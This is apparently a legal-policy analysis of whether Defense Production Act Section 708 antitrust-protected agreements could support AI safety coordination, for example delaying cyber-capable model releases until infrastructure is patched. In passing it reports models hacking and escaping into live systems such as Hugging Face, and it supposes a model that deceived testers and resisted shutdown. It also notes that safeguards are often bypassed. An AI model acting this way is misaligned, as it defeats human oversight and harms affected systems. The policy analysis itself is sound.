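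Critics of broad uses of the Act often concede that its text leaves room for them. *Low Energy Fridays*, a series from the free-market R Street Institute, complains that the definition's ambiguity gives the president "almost limitless opportunity" to invoke the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The U.S. Army War College's *Defense Production Act 1950–2020* suggests that Congress might remove emergency preparedness from the definition to return the Act to its original purpose. Critics have a motive to exaggerate how far presidents can go, but the proposal to remove emergency preparedness makes sense only if including it broadens what the Act covers.

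## Would AI safety work count as protecting critical infrastructure?

The Act's definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", which is not limited to threats from terrorism. The U.S. Code defines critical infrastructure as "any systems and assets, whether physical or cyber-based", that are so vital to the United States that their "degradation or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact on national security", including economic security and public health or safety.

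Under this part of the definition, developers could argue that AI models and data centers are themselves critical infrastructure, so securing them counts as protecting it. They could instead argue that AI endangers power grids, banks and hospitals, so limiting its dangerous capabilities protects that infrastructure. The second argument is better, mainly because it does not depend on how officials classify AI.

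### What the definition requires

The Act's 2003 definition of critical infrastructure closely follows a better-known one from 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the 2001 definition focuses on particular systems and assets and measures how critical they are by what would happen if the country lost them. The Act's definition takes the same approach, though its term "degradation" seems to set a slightly lower bar than the 2001 law's "incapacity", since a degraded power grid may still deliver some power.

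The Act doesn't require a system to be officially designated before it counts as critical infrastructure, so AI could qualify without a designation. By contrast, the Act's definition of "critical technology" includes technologies that the President designates as essential to national defense. Officials who had declined to call AI critical infrastructure for other purposes would still need to explain why they were calling it that under the Act.

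The Act's definition of national defense does not include the words "under emergency conditions", which the U.S. Congress used in the Act's findings when it called for protecting infrastructure operations. A critic might still cite the findings to argue that protection means only keeping services running during a crisis. But a utility needs to protect its control systems before an emergency begins.

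### Are AI models and data centers critical infrastructure?

The federal government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, financial services, and healthcare. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has no entry for AI or data centers, but it has one for information technology. CISA describes that sector as providing "hardware, software, and information technology systems and services", in a passage quoted in the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure*. An AI model is software, so it arguably belongs to that sector already.

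Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector, however, does little to show that a developer's systems are themselves critical. By 2006 the Department of Homeland Security had listed 77,069 assets in a national database, including petting zoos and water parks. A later list of priority assets had only 1,404 entries in 2021. Developers would have to show that losing their own systems would be debilitating.

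The clearest recent government statement supports treating data centers, rather than models, as critical infrastructure. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", and gave communications infrastructure and data centers as examples. But GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he described AI itself as derived from critical infrastructure. He also said CISA was moving away from labeling whole industries and toward identifying the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm. A large data center fits that approach better than the AI industry as a whole.

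Congress has moved in a similar direction. In House testimony, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, treated data centers as parts of the existing communications and information technology sectors. MeriTalk's *data centers satellites could gain critical infrastructure label* reports that lawmakers at the hearing considered designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, a May 2026 bill, would have CISA "identify data centers that should be treated as critical infrastructure", which implies that not all of them should be.

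The case for counting AI models as critical infrastructure is that much else depends on them. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American infrastructure. In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for AI to become a new critical infrastructure sector. It argued that so many services rely on "a handful of foundation models" that one attack could spread across several sectors (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

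Customers can often switch models, which weakens the case for treating any one model as critical infrastructure. If one company's model stopped working tomorrow, many customers could use a rival's by the afternoon, and the loss would be expensive but not debilitating. The case gets stronger as hospitals and utilities build particular models into systems they cannot quickly change. It is also stronger for data centers, because an attack on a large one could take down many services together. Johnson notes that Iranian drones have already attacked data centers that Amazon owns.

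Some former officials expect the government to designate some AI as critical infrastructure. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at the Department of Homeland Security, thinks the designation will one day cover at least frontier models, perhaps through an existing sector. Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, told CyberScoop that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually get it. Under a program the department started in July, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors, so the government may not need to create a new one.

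As of late November, supporters were still lobbying for AI to be designated critical infrastructure. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports sources' fears that the label would mostly help companies and federal agents exchange information about AI's critics. An older Mercatus Center brief objects that federal policy already lets officials classify "nearly anything and everything" as critical infrastructure, which suggests that they would have little trouble including AI if they wanted to.

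Even if the critical infrastructure label applied, it would cover only part of AI safety. It would support agreements to protect AI from attackers, for example by sharing warnings about break-ins or making data centers harder to sabotage. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, already directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that work could include information sharing and joint testing, so developers would have an existing government effort to support.

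The risk of theft does not help show that a model is vital, because a thief who copies its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) leaves the original running. But if the model qualifies as critical infrastructure for other reasons, guarding it against theft is an ordinary form of protection.

Preventing a model from harming other people is harder to classify as protecting critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include "evaluation and alignment systems" in the new sector, but that would make those systems infrastructure to protect, without making every safety test a form of infrastructure protection. A coordinated pause fits even less well, because nobody yet relies on a model that its developer has not trained or released.

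### Does AI endanger infrastructure that is already critical?

The other argument starts from systems that everyone agrees are important. It depends on evidence that AI could damage them, and that evidence became much stronger in 2026.

By May, Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, the company gave access to selected private organizations and the federal government so they could prepare. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would have taken people about 20 hours. The model could carry out the attack with some reliability. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities.

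Models have also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies after frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing. In September, CISA's acting director named AI among the causes of vulnerabilities that could be devastating, according to The Record's *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (2026).

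AI is not behind every infrastructure failure. After a string of outages in November, Andersen said that no cyberattack was tied to the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of flights. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, also reports Andersen's worry that the AI-fueled "vulnpocalypse", a flood of newly found software flaws, had distracted people from preparing for ordinary breakdowns. But protecting infrastructure means reducing risk, so officials need not wait for an AI system to cause a blackout before they act.

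President Trump officially linked AI to protecting critical infrastructure on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told officials to help infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also told them to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and check software flaws and coordinate the patches.

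The order's other main part concerns new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials choose those partners together, partly to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure".

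This is the best official support for the argument that controlling who gets a powerful model, and when, can protect infrastructure. The administration has gone further at least once, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

However, the order does not mention the Defense Production Act. It covers each developer's dealings with the government, and gives developers no permission to make agreements with one another. Trump also presented it as a way to deploy secure technology "rapidly", and ruled out using its section on new models to justify mandatory licensing. The 30-day period was something of a compromise, because industry representatives had argued that a longer one would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.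 An administration with these priorities might support a short delay but reject a long pause.

### How direct must the link be?

The Act gives no test for what counts as protecting critical infrastructure. The word "directly" limits the first sentence of the definition of national defense but does not appear in the sentence about infrastructure, so supporters could reasonably infer that a looser link is enough.

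There has to be some limit to what counts as protecting critical infrastructure, though. Better schools would eventually give the power grid better engineers, but nobody would describe schooling as infrastructure protection. Almost every serious danger could affect a power station or a hospital, so if any such effect were enough, Congress would have had little need to list homeland security separately.

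Federal practice offers two ways to decide what counts as protecting critical infrastructure. One is to identify particular assets and protect them. The other, which CISA has used since soon after its founding in 2018, is to ask whether essential services can continue, and the agency has a list of 55 "national critical functions" for this purpose. General work on AI is easier to count under the second approach, because so many functions depend on software. But the Act's definition refers to "systems and assets", and Andersen wants CISA to concentrate on specific ones. Developers would have a much stronger case if they could name the kinds of systems at risk and explain how their agreement would make damage to them less likely.

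Ball and Frazier also doubt that the President could use the Act to force developers to submit a model for testing if it has little direct connection to a specific, ongoing national defense effort. They wrote in May, before Executive Order 14409, and developers could now point to the clearinghouse as an ongoing effort. Their objection is also weaker against a voluntary agreement, which doesn't force developers to do anything. Officials would still have to explain why the clearinghouse counts as national defense under the Act, and the best explanation is that it protects infrastructure.

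### An example: delaying a release until others patch their software

Suppose several developers have models that can find serious flaws in an operating system used by hospitals, banks and water utilities. They agree not to release such models to the public until the system's maker has patched the flaws.

Arguing that AI is critical infrastructure does not help much. The unreleased models are not yet vital to anyone, and the delay does not make them more secure. If data centers run the same operating system, the delay protects them too, but in the same way it protects the hospitals, by keeping a dangerous tool away from attackers.

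The argument that AI endangers other infrastructure fits very well. Officials can name the software and the services that depend on it, and explain how an attacker would use the model. The delay has a natural end, because a patch removes the danger that justified it. Extra time could also prevent accidents. Boguslaw mentions reports that hasty patches for flaws found by AI caused recent outages in aviation and banking, so software makers may need time to test a patch as well as write it.

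A delay alone would not fix any flaws, so the developers would need to let defenders use the models in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They would also have to decide what "patched" means. A software maker may publish a patch in days while a small utility takes months to install it. An agreement that waited for the last utility might never end, so a fixed time limit would be easier to defend.

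The agreement should also cover only flaws that matter to infrastructure. A bug in a popular video game does not count. Delaying a model's release would lose most of its value if an outside company released an equally capable open-weight model, because attackers could use that one. Developers might also be able to release their models with the hacking abilities blocked. If the blocks were reliable, holding back the whole model would add no protection. But users have repeatedly found ways around such safeguards, so officials could reasonably doubt that blocking was enough.

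### Loss of control and harms with no infrastructure target

Now suppose that the developers delay a model because it deceived its testers and tried to avoid being switched off. They cannot say which systems it would damage or how, and they have no patch to wait for, so it is unclear when the delay should end. Executive Order 14409 covers models only for their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a deceptive model that was poor at hacking.

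Supporters could answer that an AI system out of human control might damage everything, including power grids. The Act does not require infrastructure to be the main target. But the same argument would apply equally well to any catastrophe, and officials could not use it to tell which safety measures protect infrastructure and which don't. The Act's text does not clearly exclude an AI safety agreement, but officials would have very little to cite in a written justification for one.

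Loss of control sometimes threatens infrastructure directly. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged chief executives in September to monitor AI agents inside critical infrastructure. If an agent helps to run a water system, testing whether it obeys an order to stop also tests the water system's safety. Developers could also agree on stronger barriers around models during testing, because models have already escaped and broken into live systems. Hugging Face itself may not be vital enough to count as critical infrastructure, but officials could plausibly argue that the next escaped model might reach a system that is.

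Other dangers may never involve infrastructure. A chatbot could give thousands of people harmful medical advice, or a company could use AI to manipulate voters, while every power station and hospital kept working. The Act's reference to "public health or safety" does not cover the medical advice, because the phrase describes what would suffer if the country lost a vital system.

An engineered pathogen is a harder case. An epidemic could overwhelm hospitals and keep power station staff at home, but most of the harm would come from the disease itself. If the developers feared that terrorists would use their model to make the pathogen, they could rely on the definition's reference to homeland security and would not need to argue that infrastructure was at risk.

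## Can it count as emergency preparedness when no emergency has been declared?

Some of the worst outcomes that AI developers fear would begin as accidents, with no terrorist involved and no particular infrastructure as the target. Emergency preparedness is the part of the national defense definition that fits those outcomes best, because it covers accidents and work done before anything goes wrong. Section 708 does not require a declared emergency either. Developers would have more trouble with the words "conducted pursuant to title VI", which probably mean that an agreement has to support a federal preparedness program, and that being useful in an emergency is not enough.

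### Is an AI catastrophe a hazard?

The Act takes the term "emergency preparedness" from Title VI of the Stafford Act. Title VI, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster resulting from a natural disaster or "an accidental or ...". Emergency preparedness means work to "prepare for or minimize the effects of a hazard" on civilians, respond once the emergency begins, and make urgent repairs to vital utilities and facilities.

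An AI catastrophe could easily be an accidental or man-caused event. If terrorists used a model to design a pathogen, people would have caused the outbreak. If a model escaped from a test and disabled the computers of a thousand hospitals, its developer would call that an accident. Even if a model pursued its own goals, people would have caused the event in the ordinary sense, whether or not they intended it, because they trained the model and connected it to other computers.

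The definition is also open-ended. Congress listed natural disasters, from hurricanes to mudslides, but didn't specify which accidental or man-caused events count. Some of Title VI's wording comes from older civil defense law, including references to shelters, the control of lighting and the search for unexploded bombs. These examples of preparedness measures don't limit the kinds of hazard that people may prepare for, even if AI looks out of place beside them.

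Slower harms fit the definition of emergency preparedness less well. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, and nobody could name the event that caused the disaster. An agreement meant to prevent that gradual loss of control would need some other basis.

The definition's focus on effects is a bigger problem. Most of the measures that Title VI lists protect people from a disaster without preventing it, as a storm shelter does in a hurricane. Elsewhere, Congress mentioned prevention when it wanted to cover it, as in the Act's definition of homeland security. The Stafford Act's general definitions describe an emergency partly by the need for federal help to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". Title VI's definition of preparedness has no word like "avert". If developers agreed never to train a certain kind of model, they would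 be trying to keep a disaster from happening, which a strict reader would call prevention.

Much safety coordination can avoid this objection. Title VI's examples of preparing for "anticipated hazards" include operational plans, "supporting agreements", research and "suitable warning systems". Developers could agree to warn one another and the government about an escaped model, to study how to contain one, and to settle in advance who would cut off its computing power. A delay in releasing a model could also count if other people used the time to limit the damage from later attacks, such as by patching hospital software. A delay would be harder to defend if its only purpose was to slow the race between developers.

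### What does "conducted pursuant to title VI" require?

A measure that fits the definition of preparedness may still not count as national defense, because the Act covers only preparedness activities "conducted pursuant to title VI". Congress repeated this condition in Title VI itself. For example, a family that stores bottled water is preparing for a hazard but is not acting pursuant to a federal statute.

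On a strict reading, an activity counts only if it belongs to a program that someone with authority under Title VI set up. That person would normally be the FEMA administrator, whom Congress put in charge of carrying out the title. On a looser reading, an agreement counts if it resembles the measures Title VI lists.

The strict reading is better. Congress could have written "emergency preparedness, as defined in title VI", and the words it chose instead would add almost nothing if an activity only had to resemble title VI preparedness. The strict reading also fits the first sentence of the national defense definition, which covers "programs" and activities directly related to them.

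Supporters of the looser reading can point out that people often describe the Act without mentioning this condition. A footnote in the Congressional Research Service's 2023 report explains the reference to Title VI by quoting the definition of preparedness, and does not discuss whether a program had to exist. But the report is a general guide for legislators, so the footnote is not much evidence about the meaning of "pursuant to".

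An agreement that FEMA made with medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic helps them slightly more. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) lists sections 402(2) and 501(b) of the Stafford Act among its legal authorities. Those sections concern federal help in major disasters and emergencies, and neither is in Title VI. FEMA still certified that the agreement was necessary for the national defense. Officials may have thought that they didn't need a Title VI program, or they may have relied on another part of the definition, such as critical infrastructure protection, since healthcare is a critical infrastructure sector. The list of authorities does not settle which. No court appears to have decided the question.

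The government could avoid the dispute by creating a program. Under *42 U.S.C. 5196* (2017), the FEMA administrator may prepare, sponsor and direct federal response plans and programs for emergency preparedness. FEMA could write an AI accident plan that relies on developers to share warnings, test their models and help contain a runaway system. The developers' agreement would then be one of the "supporting agreements" that Title VI mentions.

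None of this requires a new law. The same official might be able to do both jobs, because by 2020 the Secretary of Homeland Security had delegated the department's Section 708 powers to the FEMA administrator. A program would also help with the rest of Section 708, which refers to threats to the national defense "or its preparedness programs", because officials would find it easier to describe a threat to a program that already existed.

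It is less certain whether FEMA could run such a program well. *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*, a white paper from Virginia's emergency management department, reports that FEMA's office for the Act had 60 full-time employees at the end of the Cold War and four at the start of the pandemic. Title VI lets the administrator delegate preparedness work to other agencies with the President's approval, so officials who know more about AI could handle the technical parts. They would have to do actual preparedness work, because if the program existed only on paper, a plaintiff could argue that officials had invented it to give a few competitors an antitrust defense.

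### Does someone have to declare an emergency?

Section 708(c)(1) does not require a declared emergency. To open talks with industry, the President need only find that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat". The conditions must already exist, but the threat need only be possible. Declaring an emergency would not settle whether the evidence about AI is good enough for that finding.

The Defense Production Act mentions emergencies where Congress wanted them to matter. Under Title III, the President must make certain determinations before the government guarantees a loan, "except during a period of national emergency declared by Congress or the President". Agencies that issue priority orders must have rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". If the whole Act applied only in declared emergencies, neither provision would make sense, and proposals to require a declared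 emergency for priority orders would be pointless.

The length of voluntary agreements supports the same reading. An agreement can last five years, and officials can renew it, which would be odd if companies could use it only during an emergency. FEMA listed August 2025 as the end date of its medical supply agreement, more than two years after the federal Covid-19 emergency ended.

Section 708(c)(3) relaxes the usual procedure if the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". Officials can then approach companies without first consulting the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, which they normally must do at least ten days beforehand. The government also normally publishes the rules for agreements at least 30 days before they take effect and gives seven days' notice of a meeting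 to develop an agreement. After such an event, it need only publish the rules and the notice as soon as practicable.

The ordinary procedure is probably available before a disaster, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to write a faster one for use afterward. Even for the faster procedure, the text requires an event and a determination by the President but does not mention a declaration.

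Section 708(c)(3) could help AI developers in some disasters. The President could use it if an escaped model shut down part of the power grid. A pathogen that killed many people but left infrastructure working might not qualify, and a warning that a model could attack the grid certainly would not. When the provision applies, it waives the ten-day consultation, but the Attorney General still has to approve the talks in advance, and officials still have to make the findings that put an agreement into effect.

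The best argument for requiring a declaration rests on two definitions in the Stafford Act. The Act defines a hazard as an "emergency or disaster", and its general definition of an emergency covers only occasions when, "in the determination of the President", states and localities need federal help. Read together, the definitions could mean that there is no hazard until the President has made that determination.

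This reading fits poorly with Title VI, which is about preparing for "anticipated hazards". Officials can expect an emergency before the President has determined that one exists. A hazard can also be a "disaster", a word the title uses without mentioning the President. In practice, FEMA regularly helps with incidents that never received a presidential declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*.

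An emergency could still matter for developers' contracts. Besides the antitrust defense, Section 708 gives companies a defense when carrying out an agreement causes them to break a contract, but only for action taken "during an emergency". If a developer promised a bank its next model by March, then delayed the model under an approved agreement when there was no emergency, it might defeat an antitrust suit and still owe the bank damages. The Act does not define an emergency for this purpose, so developers would be wise to allow for such delays in their contracts.

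### Agreements in peacetime and in a pandemic

Officials have kept agreements under Section 708 in force through years of peace. The best example is the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which the Department of Transportation's Maritime Administration first published in 1997. Shipping companies promise the military space on their vessels and related services, such as container handling. The agency's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) extends the agreement until October 2029.

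The companies plan with the military in peacetime and remain on standby until the government activates one of three stages, each of which can bring in more ships. In the 2024 notice, the maritime administrator found that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense, without citing a declared emergency. The Justice Department made the separate finding required on competition. The military can also call for the ships without a declaration if the Secretary of Defense decides that national security requires them.

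Under a similar agreement, tanker operators commit to contributing capacity for carrying petroleum when the military needs it, according to the Maritime Administration. The agency replaced the agreement's 2008 version in 2022, after holding a public hearing on the new text.

These agreements are strong evidence that officials can act without a declared emergency, but much weaker evidence about Title VI. The sealift notice uses the term "emergency preparedness agreement", but so does a shipping statute, and the notice does not cite the Stafford Act as an authority. Carrying troops' equipment and fuel is also close to the military core of the definition, so officials had less need to rely on the part about civilian emergencies. Finally, shipping companies promise to make more ships available to the government, whereas AI developers in a coordinated pause would promise to make less available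 to everyone.

AI developers could still copy the structure of the sealift agreement, whose members mostly plan in peacetime and have the most freedom to coordinate their commercial services during a military contingency. The developers could agree now on tests, warning signs and lines of communication, but have any restriction on training or release take effect only when a named official activated it. Officials would find that easier to justify as preparedness than a restriction that took effect on the day the developers signed.

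The medical supply agreement is closer to AI safety in that it dealt with a danger to civilians. It was also unusual. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Defense Production Act* (2025) that FEMA was the only agency it reviewed to have made a new voluntary agreement since 2018. According to the Virginia white paper, part of the problem FEMA was trying to solve was that ten suppliers were competing for the same fabric to fill government orders for respirators and ventilators. The agreement let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies under FEMA's supervision.

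Emergency declarations over Covid-19 were already in force when FEMA made the agreement, so nobody had to defend it as preparation for a crisis that might never come. But FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020), which announced the first meeting, said the agreement would address "pandemics in general, and COVID–19 specifically". The final text defined a pandemic to include an epidemic for which the FEMA administrator thought a declaration was likely.

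FEMA could therefore have used the agreement before a declaration, but not before an epidemic. The disease had to have spread across a large area and to pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. Companies could not act under the agreement until FEMA activated it. An AI agreement with a similar trigger might let developers work together once a model had escaped and begun copying itself to other computers. An agreement to restrict models before any incident would go beyond what FEMA approved in 2020. FEMA's agreement was also meant to increase supply, as the shipping agreements were.

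FEMA's experience shows why waiting for an emergency could be a mistake. The agency announced its first meeting on 12 May 2020, took public comments until 5 June, and published the finished agreement on 17 August. That took about three months during a pandemic, and an escaped model could do its damage in days. The Virginia white paper recommends making voluntary agreements before a major incident and describes this as far better than ordering companies to "turn on a dime" during one.

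## What must officials find before an agreement takes effect?

Even an agreement made well before any disaster needs three findings from officials to take effect. The President or a delegate must find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The official who will run the agreement must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General must then find that officials could not reasonably achieve the same purpose through an agreement that harms competition less, or without any agreement.

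Officials probably already have enough evidence to support the threat finding for some AI dangers. The Attorney General's finding would be much harder to justify because AI developers already work on safety in several ways that don't require a Section 708 agreement.

### Who makes each finding

Congress let the President delegate the threat finding, but only to someone the Senate has confirmed. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) gave this power to the head of every agency that has other powers under the order, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Commerce looks like the natural choice for AI because the order gives it the priority powers over all materials and services that no other department handles, and its standards institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

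Agencies have treated the delegation differently. The maritime administrator made the threat finding for the sealift agreement in 2024. But the Energy Department's rules for agreements with nuclear companies, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), let the department consult industry only "upon a finding by the President". The statute seems to allow either approach. Because an AI agreement would be unusual, the companies' lawyers would probably want the President's own signature.

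The official who will administer the agreement makes the certification and sends Congress a copy of the agreement. That official must also be someone to whom the President could delegate the threat finding.

The law assigns the last finding to the Attorney General, but in practice the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division makes it. A regulation cited in the department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) gives that official all of the Attorney General's functions under Section 708. A delegate also needs the Attorney General's approval before talking to companies, so the antitrust chief could block an AI agreement before any meeting or refuse the finding after months of negotiation. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chair both times, but the chair has no veto.

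### The rules for making an agreement

Section 708 requires agencies to have rules for developing agreements. FEMA's rules, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (44 CFR part 332, 1981), require the "sponsor", the official who proposes an agreement, to first send the Attorney General and the FEMA administrator a document that states the agreement's purpose, its proposed participants and the factual basis for the threat finding. The sponsor therefore can't just repeat the words of the statute in this document.

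If the Attorney General approves the proposal, the sponsor chairs meetings to draft the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates, must attend. The public may also attend, unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect classified information, confidential business information or information that another law keeps secret. A sponsor would have good reason to close a discussion of how to get past a model's safeguards, but could do so only to protect one of those kinds of information.

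After the sponsor certifies the agreement, the FEMA administrator must approve the certification before the Attorney General considers it. The rules also put the sponsor under FEMA's "direction and control", and a Secretary of Commerce acting as sponsor might object to that.

A pause has a further problem under these rules, which describe voluntary agreements as helping defense by "developing preparedness programs and expanding productive capacity and supply". Section 708 itself has no such language. Joint testing could be part of a preparedness program, but a pause would not expand capacity or supply. Because the rules void any term inconsistent with them, a plaintiff could argue that a promise to pause was void. The argument is not especially strong, since the passage reads as a general description rather than a list of permitted terms, but a careful sponsor would want to avoid it.

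An agency can avoid FEMA's rules by writing its own, as the Energy Department did in August 2025. The department's rules don't require FEMA's approval, but they keep similar language about expanding capacity and supply. The department published a draft agreement on 17 November and gave the public one week to comment, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025). The antitrust chief made the competition finding on 12 December, less than four months after the rules came out. Those rules cover only nuclear energy companies, so the sponsor of an AI agreement would have to use FEMA's rules or write its own. But the Energy Department's timeline suggests that an administration that wanted an AI agreement could move quite fast.

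### What a threat finding could say about AI

A threat finding about hacking might read like this:

> Frontier AI models can find and exploit flaws in software that hospitals, banks and utilities use. Developers are preparing to release more of these models before many operators can fix their systems. These conditions may pose a direct threat to the protection of critical infrastructure.

Officials already have evidence for most of this. They could cite the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos, Anthropic's decision to hold that model back, and the models that broke into Hugging Face. They may also have better evidence that isn't public. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarizes Executive Order 14409 as calling for classified benchmarking of AI models. The government's own results would be more persuasive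 than a developer's warnings about its product, since the developer stands to gain an antitrust defense.

Officials have not required a "direct" threat to be immediate. The Department of Energy justified its nuclear fuel consortium by saying that the country lacks enough domestic fuel "to meet projected demand". That projected shortage is no more immediate than a hacking tool that already works. AI developers could therefore cite the consortium if a critic objected that a model does no harm to a hospital until somebody uses it to attack one. The comparison helps them only partly, because the Act lists energy by name among national defense programs, and Haynes Boone links the consortium to a declared national energy emergency.

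To support a finding about biological weapons, officials would need test results showing that a model gives real help to people who could not otherwise make a pathogen. They could keep the details secret and publish only the conclusion.

Loss of control is harder to put into a finding because Section 708 requires an existing condition. Officials could truthfully write that models have escaped from a test and attacked a company's systems without anyone asking them to, which is an existing condition. But they would then have to predict that more capable models might do the same with much worse results. A possible future loss of human control over AI is not an existing condition, even if it is the danger that worries the developers most.

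### What the certification could say

The administering official has to certify that the agreement is "necessary" to help provide for the national defense. The Energy Department could easily do this for the nuclear consortium because President Trump had issued an executive order telling it to seek agreements under Section 708. The department certified that its agreement was necessary to carry out that order's purpose. The sponsor of an AI agreement has no similar order to cite.

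The sponsor would instead have to explain why developers would not do the same thing separately:

If only one developer delays a dangerous model, it will lose customers to its rivals. The head of the developers' industry group has testified that antitrust concerns keep developers from discussing some risks at all. Developers are unlikely to coordinate a delay unless the government approves it.

The failure of the 2023 open letter supports a finding that an agreement is needed, as does Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. But Anthropic held back Mythos by itself and announced its own delays in November, so an official could conclude that developers can restrain themselves when they think the danger is serious enough.

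The sponsor has a good answer to that. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos gained little time because OpenAI soon caught up, and the November delays are only weeks long. But this answer works only for dangers that several companies' models share. If just one model is dangerous, its developer can hold it back without an agreement.

### Why the Attorney General's finding is the hardest

The Attorney General has to decide whether the agreement's purpose could reasonably be achieved by an agreement that restricts competition less, or without any agreement. The result depends heavily on how officials define that purpose. Section 708 describes it as helping provide for the national defense, and there is always some other way to do that, so the test would be almost impossible to pass if taken literally.

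The Justice Department has used a much narrower purpose in practice. Its *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025) says the nuclear agreement's purpose is "to establish a consortium and plans of action" that will secure the fuel supply chain. Officials can easily find that only a consortium will achieve this purpose, because the purpose is to establish one. The sponsor of an AI agreement would be wise to avoid such a circular purpose, but would still want a specific one. For example, "Keep models that can attack hospital software from the public until hospitals have installed the patches" leaves far fewer alternatives than "make AI safe".

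Even with a narrow purpose, the Attorney General would have to deal with what companies and officials are already doing.

The leading developers already have a safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). An Attorney General who opposed an agreement could cite that report as proof that companies do not need one. Supporters could respond by citing the Forum head's testimony that its members had avoided discussing countermeasures. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the companies did this work outside the Forum, so the Attorney General would need to find out what they had shared.

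Miller's argument that existing law already leaves room for joint safety work also weakens the case for Section 708. In *Buist*, developers have good reason to say that their cooperation is lawful, but to get an agreement they must show that the law is hindering it. The two claims are consistent because the cost of a lawsuit can deter lawful conduct, but plaintiffs would surely quote the second in court.

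Government testing under the 30-day access program in Executive Order 14409 doesn't require rivals to agree on anything, because each developer deals with officials separately. If an agreement's only purpose were to detect dangerous abilities before release, the Attorney General could reasonably conclude that this program already serves that purpose.

The program is voluntary and concerns only cyber capabilities, and 30 days may be too short for software makers to fix the flaws the model finds. But the President could close some of these gaps without Section 708. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order set the period at 90 days. Restoring the longer period would require only a new order, and it would restrict competition less than an agreement among rivals to wait.

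On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies were to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

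The Accord is a strong alternative to an agreement on joint testing, because outside auditors could do some of the same checking without showing rivals one another's products. It is a weak alternative to a coordinated pause, because the reported commitments cover how each company governs itself, and none makes a company wait because a rival's model has failed a test. The Accord's timing is also a problem for supporters of an agreement, since nobody can show that the Accord has failed until the auditors have done some work.

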